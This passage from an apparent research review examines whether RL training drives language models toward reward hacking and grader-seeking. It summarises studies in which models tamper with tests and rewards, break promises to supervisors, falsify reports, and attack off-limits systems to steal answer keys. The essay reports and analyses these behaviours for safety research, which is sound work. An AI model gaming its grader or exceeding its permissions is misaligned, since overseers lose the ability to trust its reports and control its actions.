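One reply is that the training algorithm can have a target that the trained model lacks. The algorithm still pushes the model toward behavior that earns more reward, so an argument about behavior during training can hold even if the model never thinks about reward. If tampering with tests earned reward and the model practiced it, the model will probably tamper with similar tests. Turner's objection is stronger against predictions about new situations, such as what the model would do if it could get the reward without doing the task. *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between an agent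 in training, which learns from reward, and an agent after training, which only acts on what it has already learned to pursue.

The writer gwern also replied, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*. In 2023 Turner added a note that his essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which don't plan with a learned model of the environment. GRPO belongs to this family, while the agent that Cohen and colleagues describe plans ahead. Turner's essay and Cohen and colleagues' paper can therefore both be right about the agents they discuss.

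This division is less clear for language models. A model trained with GRPO can plan in its chain of thought, and its pretraining text may have included descriptions of graders and reward. If reasoning about the grader helps the model earn reward, then by Turner's own account training will strengthen that reasoning. Whether this happens has to be tested empirically, because it can't be deduced from the definition of reinforcement learning.

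### Does training come close to the optimum?

In mathematics, training often doesn't reach the optimum that these arguments assume. Yue and colleagues' model lost coverage even on its training problems, which would not happen at the unrestricted optimum, and Mroueh's model fell far short of the success rates that his recursion predicts. Training can get much closer to the optimum on a narrow task such as the Manufactoria puzzles.

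This evidence matters most for arguments about capability. The claim that a sufficiently trained model will find every proof its verifier would accept requires the model to find even the rarest solutions, which training is most likely to miss. For a model to exploit an obvious loophole, training only has to make considerable progress in that direction, which it can do while the policy is still far from optimal.

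A policy that falls short of the optimum isn't necessarily safer. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with agents trained by PPO. Their reward depended on keeping simulated needs satisfied, and an easy action reset those needs. Solving the task was the optimal policy under this reward, yet the agents learned to use the reset and stopped solving the task. Anyone reasoning from the optimum would have been wrongly reassured that the agents would solve it.

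The researchers then used an automatic search to choose the reward. When they added a free reset action and retrained the agent on the selected reward, it did worse than an agent rewarded only for the task.

### Is the optimum specific enough?

Without a KL penalty, every policy that always earns the reward is optimal. An argument that optimization in the limit produces a behavior still works if all of these policies show that behavior. For example, with a perfect verifier, none of them gives a wrong answer on the training problems. The argument fails if the reward merely permits the behavior, as it does with the unreadable reasoning in Sullivan and Koller's proof about language drift.

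*SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when reward hacking will begin, includes coding environments where a program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or a weaker check that the model can exploit. An honest solution and a successful hack both earn 3.5, so we can't determine from the reward alone which one an optimal policy would choose.

A KL penalty makes the optimal policy unique, but that policy's behavior depends on the base model. Suppose the base model solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and hacks it 0.1% of the time. With a weak penalty, the optimal policy always earns the full reward but keeps the base model's ratio of honest solutions to hacks, so about 1% of its responses are hacks. Now suppose the base model solves a harder problem honestly once in a million tries and still hacks it 0.1% of the time. Then 99.9% of the optimal policy's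 responses are hacks, although the reward function and the base model's hacking rate haven't changed.

The problem is worse for predictions about motivation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do equally well in training. For example, a model might aim for a high score, or for passing tests as an end in itself. These aims could produce identical behavior in every training episode but different behavior once there are no tests or scores.

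Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also considers it far from certain that such motivations will arise. Inoculation prompting, for example, could prevent them. The training prompt permits the exploit, so using it isn't disobedient, and a model motivated to follow instructions can earn nearly as much reward as one motivated to get reward.

Cotra therefore has to show that exploiting raters earns the most reward, and also explain why training would favor a motive that leads to takeover over other motives that score equally well. Predicting that a model will exploit a particular flawed test doesn't require that explanation.

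### Can sampling find a way there?

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which policies the reward function evaluates. This is a serious problem for predictions about difficult proofs, because the model has to find each solution while working on that particular problem. An unwanted strategy that works on many problems may be easier to find, because the model could find it while working on any of them.

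Suppose one way of fooling the checker works on every problem, and the model tries it once in 100,000 rollouts. If each training step uses 8,192 rollouts, a given step has an 8% chance of including an attempt, and the first hundred steps have a 99.97% chance of including at least one. If the attempt succeeds while the other 15 rollouts in its group fail, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, the highest possible in a group of 16. An evaluator who drew 1,000 samples from the base model before training would have had a 99% chance of seeing no attempts.

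Sharpening is therefore not reassuring by itself. If training raises the frequency of a reward hack from 0.1% of responses to 90%, the strategy was already in the base model, and an evaluator who drew 10,000 samples from that model would have seen it, but users of the trained model would encounter it constantly.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training will favor reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without such reasoning. A habit that suits one environment helps only there, whereas asking what the grader will check could help in all of them. In the model, reasoning about reward comes to dominate even from a very low starting probability if training is diverse enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more diversity is needed. A comment on *Physics of RL* notes that this result depends on whether updates carry over between environments, and that reasoning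 about reward might also help a model find effective strategies faster.

The starting model affects how readily hacking develops. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned two models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of exploits. When asked to look for exploits of 13 new types, both found about 35%. Without this request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI speculates that this difference is related to how slowly Qwen learned to hack in reinforcement learning. Testing whether a model can find exploits when asked may therefore be a poor way to predict how quickly it will learn to use them unasked during training.

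Training that rewards the opposite behavior may override a model's good starting disposition. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that character training, which teaches a model to act on stated values or rules, did not prevent reward hacking in gpt-oss-20b. The researchers trained the model on coding environments with exploitable tests, then measured hacking on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions.

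### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a production training run made a model more responsive to its grader. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems. They examined four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

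A model that does what its developers want is hard to tell apart from one that does what its grader rewards, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. So the researchers made two copies of a checkpoint and changed their beliefs about both by fine-tuning each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One set of documents said that the grader rewards one style of code and that users or developers prefer another, and the other set swapped the two styles.

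If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the rate at which the model uses feature $f$ when the grader prefers it and the other party doesn't, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where the logit of a rate is the logarithm of its odds. A positive value means that the model tends to side with the grader. Giving the two parties opposite preferences rules out a simple confusion. Without the conflict, a model might write loops because the grader rewards them or because it infers that users must like them too.

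The researchers used three neutral features of Python code, such as single or double quotation marks, and 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the tendency to side with one over the other changed comparatively little.

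They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with the last column calculated from the two rates:

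| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, 87% is close to the rate before fine-tuning, so the main effect came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

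To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. The average gap in the grader's favor on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

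This is some of the best evidence that training pushes models in the direction that limit arguments predict, because the o3 run wasn't designed to produce reward-seeking. The researchers considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents more thoroughly, and found none that adequately explained the change. The study doesn't show that training would end in a model that always follows its grader, or how o3 behaved after safety training.

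This comparison also doesn't show whether reinforcement learning sharpens existing strategies or discovers new ones. The early checkpoint was already somewhat sensitive to the grader, but it had been through some reinforcement learning, so that sensitivity could have come from pretraining or from the start of the run. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, both checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. How often a model mentions its grader is evidently a poor measure of how much its behavior depends on what the grader rewards.

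### Hacker-Opus

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) created a model likely to show the problem in an extreme form. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They consider this a plausible proxy for a real run in which the developer made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

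The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat on its training tasks and then did much worse things in simulated tests. To steal an answer key, it attacked computer systems that its instructions had placed off limits, even after describing those systems as real. It was willing to tamper with its own reward and to give dangerous advice if a grader would reward it. Its chain of thought expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The checkpoint that training started from never made unauthorized attacks in these simulations.

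Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no misconduct that would earn a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or obtain reward beyond the current episode. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that Hacker-Opus refused to help ordinary users with harmful plans, but that Anthropic could change this by stating that the response would be graded and making the grader visible.

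This result supports part of the limit argument. Training that rewarded cheating produced a model willing to take harmful actions for reward, some much more serious than the cheating it had practiced. The result doesn't support the stronger prediction that such a model will try to secure its reward over the long term, the danger that concerns Cohen and colleagues. A model could have good reason to hide such plans, so finding no evidence of them in these tests doesn't rule them out.

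Misbehavior sometimes spreads beyond graded tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe an earlier Anthropic result in which models that learned to hack production coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Both experiments rewarded the same general kind of cheating, but the cheating generalized differently in each, and neither outcome follows from the optimal policy on the training tasks.

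The attacks look like discovery in the sense used for mathematics problems, since the starting checkpoint never made one. But the checkpoint could have had a tendency to attack that was too rare to appear in a limited number of simulations. In either case, observing the starting checkpoint would have given little warning. Observing the finished model isn't always enough either. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its released models, Anthropic said its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misalignment this severe.

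### Why the path matters

In the clearest cases of discovery, what the model discovered depended on the steps that training happened to reward. This weakens the support that discovery seems to give limit arguments. Even if training can reach strategies that the base model never produces, it may not eventually reach the optimum.

On the Manufactoria puzzles, for example, the policy that solves every puzzle was optimal from the start, but the model reached it only with help from partial credit or the right easier puzzles. Someone who knew only the final reward would have predicted the same outcome with or without that help.

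The same applies to unwanted strategies. Suppose an attack has three stages and a model carries out each one 1% of the time, so it completes the attack once in a million attempts. If separate environments reward each stage as a small cheat, training might raise each rate to 50%, and the model would complete the attack 12.5% of the time. If the developer had fixed the environment that rewards one of the stages, that stage's rate would have stayed at 1% and the model would complete the attack only 0.25% of the time. A task that rewards the complete attack has the same optimal policy in both cases.

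Chance and starting conditions also affect the outcome of training. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how a behavior that is ahead at the start of training can increase its lead, which is how response A displaced response B in the earlier example. In *Echo Chamber*, doubling the amount of one kind of pretraining data led a model to settle on a less accurate format.

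*CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) found a similar dependence in search agents. The study divided each attempt into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing queries and extracting the answer. Either the trained agent or its starting version filled each role. Testing all 16 combinations showed how much each role contributed to the gain from training, which was as large as 32 percentage points. Writing queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. Extracting answers accounted for more of it in larger models and in those that already gave well-formatted answers. In smaller base models, the gain relied on reasoning and search decisions improving together. Similar rewards for correct answers therefore improved different skills, depending on what the model could do beforehand.

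Redwood Research's behavioral selection model predicts that a pattern of reasoning will become common to the extent that it leads to behavior that training reinforces, and to the extent that the model was already inclined toward it. This resembles Korbak and colleagues' description of the penalized optimum as a prior updated by evidence. The behavioral selection model helps organize a prediction but doesn't provide numerical estimates.

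### Predicting traits without assuming the optimum

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait, such as a misaligned behavior, more or less common. Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed the framework and report that they verified it across several training pipelines. Apollo Research argues that such measurements would give researchers a common basis for testing arguments that are now mostly qualitative, and would help developers address the causes of misaligned traits.

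*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how a calculation of this general kind can work. It uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to track how selection changes the average value of a trait. Let $s(y)$ measure how strongly a response $y$ shows the trait, and let $T_t$ be its average under the policy $\pi_t$. If every response keeps the same trait score, the equation is

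$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \text{Cov}_{\pi_t}(w, s), \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}$$

The trait becomes more common if the responses that show it gain more probability than average. The reward doesn't have to mention the trait.

Suppose 10% of a model's responses to a problem mention the grader. Those responses are correct 60% of the time and the rest are correct 40% of the time. An update multiplies the weight of each correct response by 1.5 and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Responses that mention the grader end up with a share of

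$$\frac{0.10 \times (0.6 \times 1.5 + 0.4)}{0.10 \times (0.6 \times 1.5 + 0.4) + 0.90 \times (0.4 \times 1.5 + 0.6)} = 0.107$$

The update has raised the share of responses that mention the grader by 0.7 percentage points, although the verifier checks only the answer. Repeating the update until every response is correct would raise that share to only 14.3%, because 6 of every 42 correct responses from the starting model mention the grader. A careless limit argument would predict that the model will end up always mentioning the grader, because doing so is correlated with correct answers. For that to happen, mentioning the grader would have to keep an advantage after the model had learned to answer correctly, or spread from other problems through shared parameters.

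The researchers tested the equation in a small simulation of GRPO and then applied it to small language models. In the simulation, they varied how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with the hidden quality that determined the reward. The equation tracked the trait's average very closely, as expected, because it is an identity that holds for any update once the new probabilities are known. Using the equation to forecast an update would require estimating $w$ beforehand, and a forecast over many updates would also require predicting how the trait's link with reward changes.

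In the simulation, a trait that no response shows can't become more or less common. But in a language model, a trait missing from a sample may still have some probability, and training on other responses can raise it. Someone who tracked only attacks on outside systems would have estimated a covariance of zero at the start of Hacker-Opus's training, because the starting checkpoint made none. Tracking the milder cheating that the 80 environments rewarded might have given an earlier warning.
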